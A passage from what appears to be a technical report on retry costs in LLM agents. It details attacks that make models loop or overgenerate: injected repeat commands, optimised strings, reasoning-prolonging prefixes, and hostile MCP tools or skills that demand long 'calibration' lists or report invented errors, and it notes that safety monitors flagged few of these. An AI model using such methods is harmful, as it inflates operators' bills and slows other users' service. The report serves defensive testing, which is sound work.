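In money, sixteen short attempts have an amplification factor of 25 without caching and about 6 with it. The lower factor assumes that the cache starts empty. If earlier calls had already cached all 6,000 starting tokens, a normal call would cost $0.0046 and sixteen attempts $0.102. The factor would then rise to 22, even though the attack would cost the shop fewer dollars than with an empty cache.

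An attacker or a poorly designed retry can also make the cache useless. According to OpenAI, the cache only works if the new prompt exactly matches an earlier one from the start, for at least 1,024 tokens on current models. Appending the failed output and the error preserves the match. Summarising the history, changing the tool definitions or putting the current time near the top of the prompt ends the match at that point. An external retry probably misses the cache too, because it starts with different instructions. Heavy traffic can have the same effect, because above about 15 requests a minute OpenAI may send some calls to machines without the saved data. Each response includes the number of cached tokens, so a team can check whether its retries get the discount.

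Some models cost more per token when the prompt is long. Claude Haiku 5.5 normally costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet, but Anthropic charges five times Haiku's normal rates for any request over 100,000 input tokens. In the long-output example, the seventh attempt would exceed that threshold. For GPT-6 Astra, a similar surcharge above 272,000 tokens doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request.

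One short loop costs the shop little. Ten thousand conversations of sixteen uncached attempts each would add $3,840 to its bill, but the attacker would have to keep all of them going. Four long outputs per conversation would instead add $8,864 with a quarter as many calls. A defender with limited time should therefore check the cap on output length as well as the number of retries.

### Whether one failure makes the next more likely

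The retry formula gives every attempt the same chance of failing, although the agent has usually left the previous failure in the context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models what happens if that leftover text causes further errors. A task consists of *T* tool calls that must all succeed. In a fresh context each call fails with probability ε₀, so an attempt succeeds with probability *s*₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ. After any failed attempt, the error rate rises to ε₁ and stays there, and later attempts succeed with probability *s*₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within *K* attempts is:

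1 − (1 − *s*₀)(1 − *s*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang fits this model to results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6 percent within three. The model matches the observed 81.2 percent if each later attempt succeeds only 11.3 percent of the time. With eight tool calls per task, the error rate per call rises about sevenfold, from 3.4 percent on the first attempt to 23.9 percent on later ones.

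Yang chose the one unknown quantity, *s*₁, to reproduce the one remaining result, so the fit had to be close and is not evidence for the model. The sevenfold increase also depends on the assumption of eight calls per task. The same data give a ratio of 3.7 for a task with one call and nearly 8 for a task with very many.

A larger problem is that the same gap can appear without contamination. Yang also reports two agents, USEagent and OpenHands, that started afresh on each of five attempts. Assuming independence, their success rates should have been 86.7 and 79.0 percent, but they were 49.5 and 44.1 percent. Yang attributes these gaps, which are about twice as large as Verdent's, to some tasks being harder than others. That explanation also works for Verdent. If the agent could never solve 18.8 percent of the tasks and solved each of the others with probability 0.937 per attempt, it would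 produce both of its published scores without contamination.

Experiments that change the context directly are better evidence. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on mistakes such as a missing argument or a renamed field. When the models chose among four candidate actions, their probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of the error message's content. Deleting the failure before retrying made exact repeats even more common, because a model that always picks its most likely output will repeat itself when given the same context. This contradicts Yang's claim that a clean restart always helps, at least for models running without randomness.

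*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that errors in the context led models to make more errors on long tasks, and that keeping only the most recent turns improved the performance of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the effect of earlier errors did not depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Such errors may therefore do little harm to an agent built on a current reasoning model.

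*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compared ways of presenting tool errors to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the best way varied by model. Llama models made severe errors about when to stop when the researchers removed the failed exchange, but not when they kept it and restated the error in a new user message. Because the effects depend on both the model and how the agent presents the error, a single higher error rate cannot represent them.

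A team can avoid this dispute by measuring the failure rate of each attempt separately. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the failure rates of the first, second and third attempts, the expected number of attempts with three retries is 1 + *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃. With a first rate of 0.3 and later rates of 0.6, this gives 1.59, compared with 1.417 for a constant rate of 0.3. The calculation holds whether the later rates are higher because of contamination, harder tasks or an attacker's document still in the context.

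### Where the time goes

Delay and cost rise at different rates, because different parts of a retry take time for different reasons. The model first reads its input. Caching shortens this step, and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that it cuts the time before the first output token by up to 80 percent.

The model then writes its output token by token, and caching does not speed this up. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 400-token output takes 8 seconds and a 16,384-token output takes about five and a half minutes. Four outputs of the longer length would take about 22 minutes. Many clients would time out before then, and the timeout could trigger a network retry in addition to the format retry.

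Deliberate waits between attempts add time but no tokens. The network retries in Strands Agents can add two minutes of waiting, whereas format retries usually start immediately. Waits help an overloaded server only if they differ between clients, since clients that fail at the same time and wait equally long will also retry at the same time. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry configurations in popular open-source Python projects, of which 35 had no delay and only one had a randomised delay.

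Queueing can spread the delay to customers whose own requests succeed the first time. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average time a request spends in the system is the average processing time divided by the share of capacity that is free. That is twice the processing time when the server is at 50 percent of capacity and ten times at 90 percent. Retries that increase the load by 80 percent, from 50 to 90 percent of capacity, can therefore make everyone's average delay five times as long. In Mehan and Saluja's worst scenario, ordinary retries lowered the share of successful requests from 55.4 to 41.5 percent because they took places in the queue from new requests.

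An average can understate the harm, so Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the delays that 50, 95 and 99 percent of requests stay within. They cite GateDrain, an attack that made small devices pass more of their images to a shared cloud model, raising its load by a factor of 2.16. In a case study of a system already close to capacity, other users' 99th-percentile delay rose more than tenfold.

### The cost of one and two retry cycles in RCR-Router

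Few studies measure complete retry cycles in multi-agent systems. *RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does so for a system in which a planner, a searcher and a recommender answer questions that require facts from several documents. The researchers injected a failure at a random step, then had the agents plan and carry out the work again once or twice.

| Run | Tokens | Time | Increase in tokens | Increase in time |
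|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 3,630 | 91.6 s | | |
| One retry cycle | 4,120 | 103.5 s | 13 percent | 13 percent |
| Two retry cycles | 4,670 | 116.8 s | 29 percent | 28 percent |

The second cycle used 550 tokens, slightly more than the first, which used 490. Each cycle lengthened the agents' sequence of steps by only a quarter, so both used far fewer tokens than repeating the whole task would have. RCR-Router also selects what each agent reads and limits it to between 512 and 4,096 tokens, so old failures can't accumulate as they do in the context-growth formula. The injected failure was not a malformed output, and the researchers fixed the number of cycles in advance. The increases are therefore closer to those of an ordinary recovery in a system that limits context than to what an attacker could cause in an agent that resends its full history.

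## Checking which inputs can make a model break its output format

Four kinds of input could plausibly make a model's attempts fail repeatedly: text containing punctuation that the format also uses, instructions that conflict with the format, noise such as swapped characters, and text that makes the model write until it reaches its token limit.

No published experiment appears to have compared the number of malformed outputs that such inputs cause with a matched benign baseline. Researchers have instead measured failed tasks, hijacked actions and very long replies. Their results help a team decide what to test, but don't include a failure rate to use in the retry formulas.

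### How often models break the format without an attacker

Published 2026 figures for ordinary use vary widely, and those for large commercial models mostly cover final answers, not tool calls. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) asked agents to find the GitHub page that a conversation referred to. With up to ten tool calls per question, 0.2 percent of final answers from Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were malformed, meaning they could not be parsed as a link to a GitHub page. The figure was 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini. These rates exclude runs that ended without a link, which made up 10.2 percent of runs for GLM-5.1 and 78.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

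Small models have much more trouble with output formats. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested tool calling in models with fewer than two billion parameters. Of 658 failures, 588 occurred because the test software could not recover usable JSON from the reply. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, failed all 20 weather requests when it always chose its most likely token, but succeeded on 70 percent of them when it chose partly at random. An attacker who found such requests could trigger a format failure with an ordinary question, and retrying without randomness would not help.

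Whether a model breaks its output format can depend as much on the schema as on the model. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed how tools were presented to models, in one case by merging them. After the merge, the software rejected 66 percent of calls from Qwen3-4B, typically because the model used an original tool's name. When the researchers ran the rejected calls as evidently intended, the model's success rate rose by 38 percentage points. In many cases, the model had chosen a suitable action and only the form of the call was wrong.

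A provider can also reject a schema before the model writes anything. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a test of structured output on 2,761 requests, providers rejected two schemas sent to GPT-5.6 and at least 245 sent to Claude. Among the requests where Claude's provider either accepted or rejected the schema, the rejection rate rose from 4.5 percent for the simplest group to 91 percent for the most complex. The test script resent each rejected request in a looser JSON mode, so a complex schema could double the number of requests even if the model produced no malformed output.

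### Text that collides with the format

JSON uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, the model has to escape it, which means putting a backslash in front so that the parser treats it as an ordinary character. Suppose the online shop adds a tool that leaves a note for the courier, and a customer wants the note to read: Ring the bell marked "Flat 2". The model should write this:

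```json
{"name": "leave_note", "arguments": {"text": "Ring the bell marked \"Flat 2\""}}
```

Without the backslashes, the parser takes the quotation mark before "Flat" as the end of the note and rejects the rest. A raw line break inside the note is also invalid JSON. Anyone whose words the agent must copy into a tool call, such as a customer, reviewer or supplier, can supply these characters. Retrying doesn't remove the cause, because the agent has to copy the same text again.

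Current models usually escape text correctly, but some still make systematic mistakes. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models from two families, comparing JSON calls with short programs that call the same tools. Three of the weaker OpenAI models encoded line breaks incorrectly in the programs, and these errors did the most harm when a program contained several calls. The study involved no attacker, and its results concern programs more than JSON.

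An unclosed bracket in the input can lead a model to add a closing bracket to its reply. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used an optimisation program to find inputs that forced chosen replies from Llama-2-7B-chat and other open models. Many of these inputs contained unclosed brackets or quotes, which the model closed in its reply as if it were still completing the user's message. A stray closing bracket would break a JSON tool call, but the researchers studied chat replies and did not test any parser.

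Models also accept imitation punctuation that a parser would reject. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) placed false field boundaries in data that agents read. Even when these boundaries did not match the real ones, the attacks succeeded in 35.8 to 43.3 percent of cases on JSON data. An attack counted as successful if the model acted on the false structure, whether or not its own output was malformed. Removing boundary characters from untrusted text nearly stopped the attacks on JSON, but it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 81.2–84.8 percent to 67.9–72.3 percent, because the web addresses and file paths that agents need also contain those characters.

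Function names in the input can cause malformed calls, as punctuation can. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, offered a tool for running tests, made 97 calls in 100 programming tasks. In 23 of those calls, it called the function named in the task instead of the tool. All 23 errors recurred when the researchers repeated those tasks, but they had fixed the random seed, so this is weak evidence of what would happen on a retry with a new seed. A customer who mentions plausible function names might cause the same error in an agent built on a similar model. A series of different names could also get past Pydantic AI's per-tool retry limit.

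### Instructions that conflict with the format

The developer's instruction to write a JSON call is only one of many instructions in the context window. A customer may ask for the answer as a poem, or a product review may contain a hidden request to reply only in full sentences. If the model complies, it writes verse or prose instead of the JSON call. This uses many extra tokens only if the agent keeps retrying until it gets a call, with the conflicting instruction still in the context each time.

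The attacker needs only a way to get text into the model's context, not technical skill or access to the model. The attack is less certain to persist across retries than an escaping problem, because each error message adds another instruction to use the correct format. No study seems to have measured which instruction the model follows after several retries.

*Break Me If You Can* (2026), a study of attempts to bypass safety training, provides the closest count of how often models keep to an output format under hostile input, though that was not its purpose. About 75 to 98 percent of JSON replies from five commercial models parsed before any repair. The study has no benign baseline for comparison.

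### The attacks in *Breaking Agents*

The most relevant experiments on agents measured task failures. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat actions or carry out irrelevant ones. Their main finding, that failure rates passed 80 percent in several scenarios, also appears in the version published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

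In the black-box threat model, the attacker cannot see inside the language model and doesn't know the details of the agent's code, but knows a few things the agent can do. That last assumption is realistic, since anyone can guess that an email agent drafts and sends messages.

The researchers tried three methods. Prompt injection added a command to repeat the previous action many times or to carry out an unrelated action. Adversarial perturbation altered the user's request with one of three existing techniques. SCPN paraphrases the request, VIPER replaces characters with similar-looking ones, and GCG adds a string of apparent nonsense optimised to push a model towards a chosen output. Adversarial demonstrations gave the agent examples of bad behaviour to copy.

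Most tests ran in an emulator, where a second language model simulated the tools. They covered 144 cases with more than 300 tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents failed to complete when the user's request contained the attack.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Injected command to repeat an action | 59.4 | 32.1 | 88.1 |
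| Paraphrase (SCPN) | 14.2 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Similar-looking characters (VIPER) | 15.1 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 15.5 | 13.2 | 20.0 |

Injection was by far the most effective method, but injecting an unrelated command instead of a repeated one raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate only to 26.4 percent. Paraphrasing and character swaps had almost no effect. Optimised strings roughly doubled Claude 2's failures.

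The researchers also built two working agents with LangChain, one that managed a Gmail account and one that analysed data in CSV files. Neither agent failed any task when it wasn't under attack. The next table shows the percentage of prompt injections that succeeded at each of three entry points.

| Where the injected text was | Gmail agent, repeated action | Gmail agent, wrong action | CSV agent, repeated action | CSV agent, wrong action |
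|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 90 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Email or data file | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate for loops fell from 90 to 20 percent when the attacker was an outsider who could only send an email. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the CSV agent ignored injected text because it treated its files as numbers to analyse, whereas the Gmail agent had to read messages for meaning. When a successful attack remained in the conversation history, it did not affect any of ten later instructions. This conflicts with Invicti's warning that a stored injection compromises every later session, although ten instructions are too few to rule out lasting effects.

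Demonstrations placed in the user's request failed in every test. When the researchers put them in the system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions, one attack in 20 succeeded.

The number of toolkits (groups of related tools) an agent had made little difference. Injected loops succeeded against 60 percent of agents with one or two toolkits and 50 percent of those with three. The particular toolkit seemed to matter more. For example, the loops succeeded against all five agents that used Twilio, a messaging service. These results are a reason to test each tool separately, but too few agents used each toolkit to rank the tools reliably.

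Zhang and colleagues did not separate parse failures from other loops. They counted a task as failed if the agent judged that it had not finished, and they checked a random sample of these judgements. The loops ran until the agent reached its iteration limit. Since the injected command was to repeat an action, many of the repeated calls may have been valid.

The failure rate also doesn't measure the extra work of recovery. An agent that wrote three malformed calls and then a correct one would count as a success, although it had made three extra model calls. As Gu and colleagues point out, monitoring that checks only answer quality can miss an attack whose main effect is extra work. The near-zero effect of character swaps therefore shows only that agents still finished their tasks, and their first attempts may have been malformed.

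All three models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. Later results suggest that resistance to injection depends strongly on the model. *ToolHazard* (2026) injected instructions through an agent's environment and measured how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed. The most damaging attack on GPT-4.1 lowered its completion rate from 78.6 to 41.3 percent, while the most damaging attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its rate only from 82.8 to 80.0 percent. The attacks also succeeded more often when tools returned free text than when they returned structured data in JSON or YAML. These figures also count completed tasks rather than malformed outputs.

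### Noise and optimised strings

Models cope well with misspelled and oddly worded requests, so random noise is a weak way to attack their understanding. Noise may work better against values that the agent must pass on exactly. Suppose a customer types the letter O for the last digit of an order number, and the shop's schema allows only digits. The model might correct the character, ask the customer about it or copy it. If it copies the letter, the validator will reject the call, and retries will keep failing until the model stops copying it. Anyone could type the wrong character, by accident or on purpose, but no one has measured how this affects retries.

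Optimised strings are more powerful but take more work to find. GCG, which needs access to a model's internal values, calculates which token changes would make a chosen output more likely. With such access, Geiping and colleagues found a string of 256 tokens that made Llama-2-7B-chat write a chosen sequence of numbers every time. The same method could probably force a malformed tool call, although nobody appears to have published an attempt.

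In a related test with a different goal, the researchers found 16-token strings that made the same model end its reply immediately, whatever text came before. In a framework that retries empty replies, such as Pydantic AI, these strings could start a loop in which the model generates almost nothing on each attempt but still processes the full context.

Teams that run an open-weight model are the most exposed, because an attacker can download the same model and optimise an adversarial string against it. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to build the string on another model and hope it also works on the target. The weak GCG results in *Breaking Agents* came from strings transferred in this way.

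### Text that drives generation to the token limit

Researchers have studied how to make a model produce overlong output far more thoroughly than any other way to break its output format, but they have not studied the cut-off tool calls that may follow.

In an early demonstration, Geiping and colleagues optimised 64 tokens to make Llama-2 chat repeat a short greeting 24 times. The mean reply grew from 128 to 6,019 tokens, and the longest of 50 replies reached 7,382. Once the repetition had taken the model out of the normal chat format, it wrote gibberish and did not stop. The researchers noted that a stricter limit on reply length would have contained the attack. In an agent, however, such a limit could cut off a long reply and leave it malformed.

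*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims to make a model repeat itself. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a phrase that has appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. Repetition in the user's message alone rarely starts this process in a chat model, so the attack optimises 30 extra tokens until the model begins to repeat them in its reply. On Llama-2-13B, the mean reply grew from 298 to 7,439 tokens under a limit of 8,192. Asking for an endless answer was much less effective. Between 0 and 11 percent of those prompts counted as successes on the 12 open models.

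Li and colleagues also built prompts on two small Llama 3 models and tried them on commercial models. They report that, with replies limited to 2,048 tokens, 43 percent of the prompts succeeded on DeepSeek-V3 and 37 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a prompt as successful if more than two of its 16 trials reached the limit, so these percentages are not the share of replies that reached it. The mean reply from DeepSeek-V3 was 927 tokens, so at most 45 percent of its replies can have reached the limit.

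Transfer was also unreliable in *ThinkTrap* (2025), where prompts built for one Llama-based model had little effect on unrelated models such as Gemini 2.0 and Kimi v2. An attacker who can query the target repeatedly has a better chance. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fed random tokens to Llama-2-7B-chat and needed about 390 attempts on average to find an eight-token input that produced a 2,000-token reply. Their improved search, which combines and alters the most promising inputs, found 2,388 such inputs across eight models, including GPT-4o.

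The newest attacks exploit reasoning. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) optimise a short prefix that makes a model open its reply with a phrase expressing doubt or a change of plan. The model then keeps reconsidering the problem. They also tested the 2024 greeting attack on newer models. The table shows mean reply lengths in tokens for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

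| Model | No attack | Greeting attack from 2024 | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 424 | 1,159 | 13,346 |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 829 | 3,298 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 364 | 1,980 |

The older attack had become much less effective and even shortened QwQ-32B's replies. A version of Chatter Attack for models whose internals are hidden still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger current model. The mean length of that model's replies grew from 240 to 2,860 tokens on GSM8K and from 3,267 to 10,577 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Miao and colleagues say their attack is less effective on models that do not reason explicitly.

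They also provide the closest measured evidence linking reply length to invalid output. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 16.4 percent. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to replies that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving a valid final answer. An agent that reached the limit while still reasoning would presumably fail to produce its tool call too.

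The claim that cut-off text would cause repeated parse failures is an inference, because none of these studies passed such text to an agent's parser, let the agent retry and counted the attempts. The attack text would normally remain in the context, so the next reply might also be too long. However, the context would also contain the error message and the failed output, which could just as easily prevent another overlong reply as encourage one.

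If the inference holds, lowering the cap on reply length reduces the tokens each failure can use but makes failure more likely. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average reply on Humanity's Last Exam would fit without the attack but exceed the cap with it. Miao and colleagues warn that lowering the cap too far would also cut off legitimate reasoning.

### A checklist for one's own agent

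A team can test all four routes with harmless text, in a test environment with a spending limit, to measure how often each kind of input causes a rejected output and how many model calls follow.

- **Measure the normal rate first.** Record malformed outputs for each tool under ordinary traffic, and separate broken syntax, schema errors, missing calls and cut-off replies. A test of 300 calls with no failures is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent.
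- **List every argument that copies free text.** Send each one quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks, unclosed brackets and fragments of other notations, and check that the tool receives exactly the original text.
- **Mention tools that do not exist.** Use several different names in ordinary sentences and see whether the model calls them, and whether each new name gets fresh retries.
- **Ask for a conflicting format.** Put the same mild request in the user's message, in a document and in a tool result, because the entry point made a large difference in *Breaking Agents*.
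- **Corrupt the values that must be exact.** Replace a digit with a similar-looking letter in order numbers, dates and codes, and check whether the agent asks the customer for a correction or keeps retrying.
- **Force a cut-off.** Lower the cap on reply length until an ordinary call no longer fits, and check that the agent does not simply repeat the request under the same cap. A long document that the model must copy into an argument tests the normal cap.
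- **Repeat each input at least 16 times.** Record the result of every attempt within each run, to show whether failures cluster on particular inputs.
- **Count calls and tokens even when the task succeeds.** Compare them with the same task without the test text.
- **Run the tests again after any change** to the model, the schemas, the prompt or the randomness setting.

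## Checking which tools can reject valid output and demand corrections

A tool can make an agent retry even when the model's output is correct, for example by returning a false format error. A courier's tracking service might reject a call from the online shop even though the call followed all of the courier's published rules.

A hostile courier could also cause retries without sending a false message. It could publish a pointless rule that models tend to break, or describe its service so misleadingly that calls keep failing. Checking calls against a schema helps in only some of these cases.

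### How a supplier's text reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools, including tools that other organisations run. An MCP server publishes the name, description and input schema of each of its tools. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the agent typically copies all of this into the context window and later adds the tool's output. The server's operator therefore writes the instructions the model reads before a call and the result or error it reads afterwards.

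An agent skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. Zheng and Chen (2026) explain in *SKILLBLOAT* that a coding agent uses a short header in each installed skill to decide whether the skill is relevant, then loads the full instructions if it is. Anyone can publish a skill on a public marketplace, and its author can write both a rule for the model to follow and the script that determines whether the model followed it.

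### Withholding the answer until the model complies

The most detailed study of this kind of attack, *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026), assumes that the attacker controls one MCP server but not the model, the agent's code or the user's request. The server returns the correct result, but only after the model has made several very long calls.

To achieve this, the attacker edits the text that describes the tool and leaves the function's name and signature unchanged. The new text requires two extra values in every call. One is a step number, and the other is a "calibration sequence", a complete list of increasing whole numbers separated by commas. The list has no use except to make the model write a lot of tokens. The server checks both values and returns one of three messages:

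- A progress message accepts the list and requests the next step, with another full list.
- A repair message rejects the list and requests it again under the same step number.
- The final message accepts the last list and returns the tool's ordinary result.

Models tend to abbreviate long lists, for example by writing a range or an ellipsis. The repair message blocks this shortcut. The step number stays the same, so the agent gets no closer to the result and the model still has to write the full list. The abbreviated list also did break the server's rule, so an agent that checked the complaint against the tool's description would find it justified.

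The attack also gets around the cap on reply length, because the cap applies to each call separately and doesn't limit the total across calls. In the experiments, each reply could contain up to 16,384 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tuned the wording with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries small changes and gives more trials to those that have worked well so far. Each trial makes one edit, chosen from 16 types, to an earlier version of the server. The search first looks for wording that makes the model go through the steps in order, then for wording that makes it write longer lists. It edits the repair message only in versions where the model has abbreviated or garbled a list. Successful versions become starting points for later searches.

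An attacker could do considerable damage without the search, since a hand-written version of the attack made models write about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per query on average. For Qwen-3-32B on one set of tasks, the search increased the average from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens. It also raised the share of runs in which the attack worked and the agent still completed the task from 51.3 to 80.5 percent.

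### Effects on tokens, energy and other users

The researchers tested six models on 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tool-use tasks. The table shows the mean number of output tokens per query and the amplification factor.

| Model | ToolBench, normal | ToolBench, attack | Factor | BFCL, normal | BFCL, attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
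| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |

The highest factor, 658, comes from the run with the fewest tokens under attack. It is high because Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 tokens per query. Zhou and colleagues call it an increase in cost, but it excludes input tokens, which make up most of the cost of a short, normal task.

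The online shop's cost would rise by a much smaller factor. Suppose its agent starts with 6,000 tokens of context and makes six equally long calls, totalling 57,255 output tokens, before it answers. At the uncached GPT-6.2 Sol prices used earlier, the task would cost about $1.06 instead of $0.025, or about 42 times as much.

The customer would usually still get the right answer. The attack took effect and the agent completed the task in 76 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and task set, compared with 84 to 100 percent of tasks completed without the attack. Two safety models that read the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks, because they check for unsafe content and a list of numbers is harmless.

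For a team that runs its own model, the attack also uses up electricity and memory. Energy use for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The attack filled much more of the key-value cache, the part of GPU memory where a serving engine keeps intermediate results for the requests it is processing. Peak use was typically below 1 percent in normal runs and between 35 and 74 percent under attack.

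The attack slowed other users' requests, cutting the speed of an ordinary workload on the same server by about half on average. The reduction in tokens per second ranged from 35 to 66 percent, depending on the model and task set. The researchers measured this on a server with eight GPUs processing 25 queries at a time, so a single attacked conversation would have a much smaller effect. A customer of a large commercial provider would be more likely to notice a higher bill than slower responses.

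All these results come from a simulated agent. The tools returned fixed placeholder data, and each task involved one question and one tool, so the agent had little opportunity to find a way of producing the list that used fewer resources.

### How real agents recover

A working agent often has such an opportunity. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the same sequence of progress, repair and final messages into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run shell commands and Python. They used commercial models with real billing. The table shows how many times more input tokens the agent used than it did for a comparable normal request.

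| Model | 50 numbers, 2 steps | 1,000 numbers, 3 steps | 2,000 numbers, 5 steps | How the agent produced the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.30 | 6.86 | 16.40 | Wrote some of it directly, then used a script |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.77 | 2.74 | 2.87 | Used a script from early on |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.79 | 5.12, task failed | Went through long trial and error |

A one-line script can produce a list of 2,000 numbers, so the models wrote far less than in the simulation. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total. Most of the extra cost came from rereading the growing history at every step. The length of the list hardly mattered for DeepSeek. An agent that can pass a script's output to a tool is therefore probably less exposed than one whose model must write every argument.

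Dong and colleagues also tried to make scripts less useful by requiring a different number at one position in each new list. DeepSeek read the required number from the previous reply and updated its script. In one such run, it used 3.14 times its normal number of tokens, only slightly more than with the fixed list.

In the most expensive run, which used the longest list, Claude filled its context window and the agent had to compress the history to continue. The run used about 310,000 input tokens, cost an estimated $1.01 instead of 19 cents, and didn't return the correct result. Repeated attempts are useful when an error is real, but here they only increased the cost. A test that measured only successful runs would have missed this run.

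These factors are rough because the normal requests were comparable but not identical to the attacked ones. When Dong and colleagues compared one Gemini run with its own matched baseline, the factor was 8.89, well below the 16.40 in the table. The dollar figures are upper limits because they ignore discounts for cached input, which made up about nine-tenths of Gemini's input in the longest test.

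### How much the repair messages contribute

*Beyond Max Tokens* does not separate the tokens added by repair messages from those added by long valid calls. A model that wrote every list in full would never receive a repair message, but it would still write tens of thousands of unnecessary tokens. The threat of rejection may therefore increase token use more than actual rejections do.

Dong and colleagues also measured only the combined effect, but they counted repairs in two successful runs with lists of 2,000 numbers. Neither run had more repairs than its normal counterpart, although token use rose by factors of 3.14 and 8.89. All the extra work in those runs came from calls that the skill's script accepted, so a limit on consecutive failed calls would not have stopped either one.

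Two runs are too few to answer the question for other models, especially weaker ones that abbreviate more often. A team can measure the share itself by recording which message came before each model call and adding up the tokens for each message type. Without that breakdown, the factor of 658 is evidence of how much a hostile tool can raise costs, but not of how much false format errors contribute.

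### Invented errors in a skill

Zheng and Chen's experiments come closer to a false format error. They rewrote skills for coding agents in 15 ways, each meant to increase token use while still letting the agent finish its task. One rewrite, "fake error retry", adds a script that reports invented errors after the agent has attempted the task. The agent then checks its work and tries again.

The experiment covered 50 skills, each with one task, on four combinations of agent and model. For each skill and combination, all 15 rewrites ran once, and the one that used the most tokens was selected. Fake error retry was selected in 26 of the 200 cases. If all 15 methods had been equally good, each would have been selected about 13 times. A language model then revised each selected skill five times, using the results of each run to guide the next revision.

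The main example is a small task in which OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had to sort the entries in a meditation log into four categories. The table shows the results with the original skill, with the error-retry version, and after the revisions.

| Skill | Total tokens | Factor | Estimated cost | Commands run | File edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38,410 | 1 | $0.21 | 3 | 0 |
| Error retry | 386,807 | 10.07 | $2.10 | 9 | 1 |
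| After revision | 1,013,561 | 26.39 | $5.41 | 28 | 10 |

With the error-retry skill, the agent ran the bundled error handler four times and checked the file's encoding and checksum, a number that reveals whether a file has changed, although the answer needed no such repairs. Besides adding false errors, the revised skill made the agent write an extra report and a table tracing each conclusion to its source, then revise them repeatedly in response to reported problems with encoding, checksums and schemas. The factor of 26.39 therefore measures the whole quality-checking routine, including the false errors.

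The costs imply that more than 98 percent of the tokens in both attacked runs were input. As in the OpenClaw tests, the agent spent most of its budget rereading its own history. Zheng and Chen calculated costs at full input prices, so caching would have lowered the actual bill.

Across all 50 tasks, the estimated cost for Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from $133.34 to $464.31, 3.5 times the normal cost. The higher total uses the most expensive rewrite for each task, so it includes methods other than error retry. The same agent's average token factor was higher, at 6.0, because the average weights all tasks equally, while large factors on cheap tasks add little to the total bill.

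The selection method also exaggerates the effect. For each task, Zheng and Chen compared the highest token use among about 20 attacked runs with the average of three normal runs. Token use varies by chance, so the highest of 20 runs would exceed the average even if the skill were harmless. In a control test, the language model produced five new versions without seeing any results, which achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from the guided revisions.

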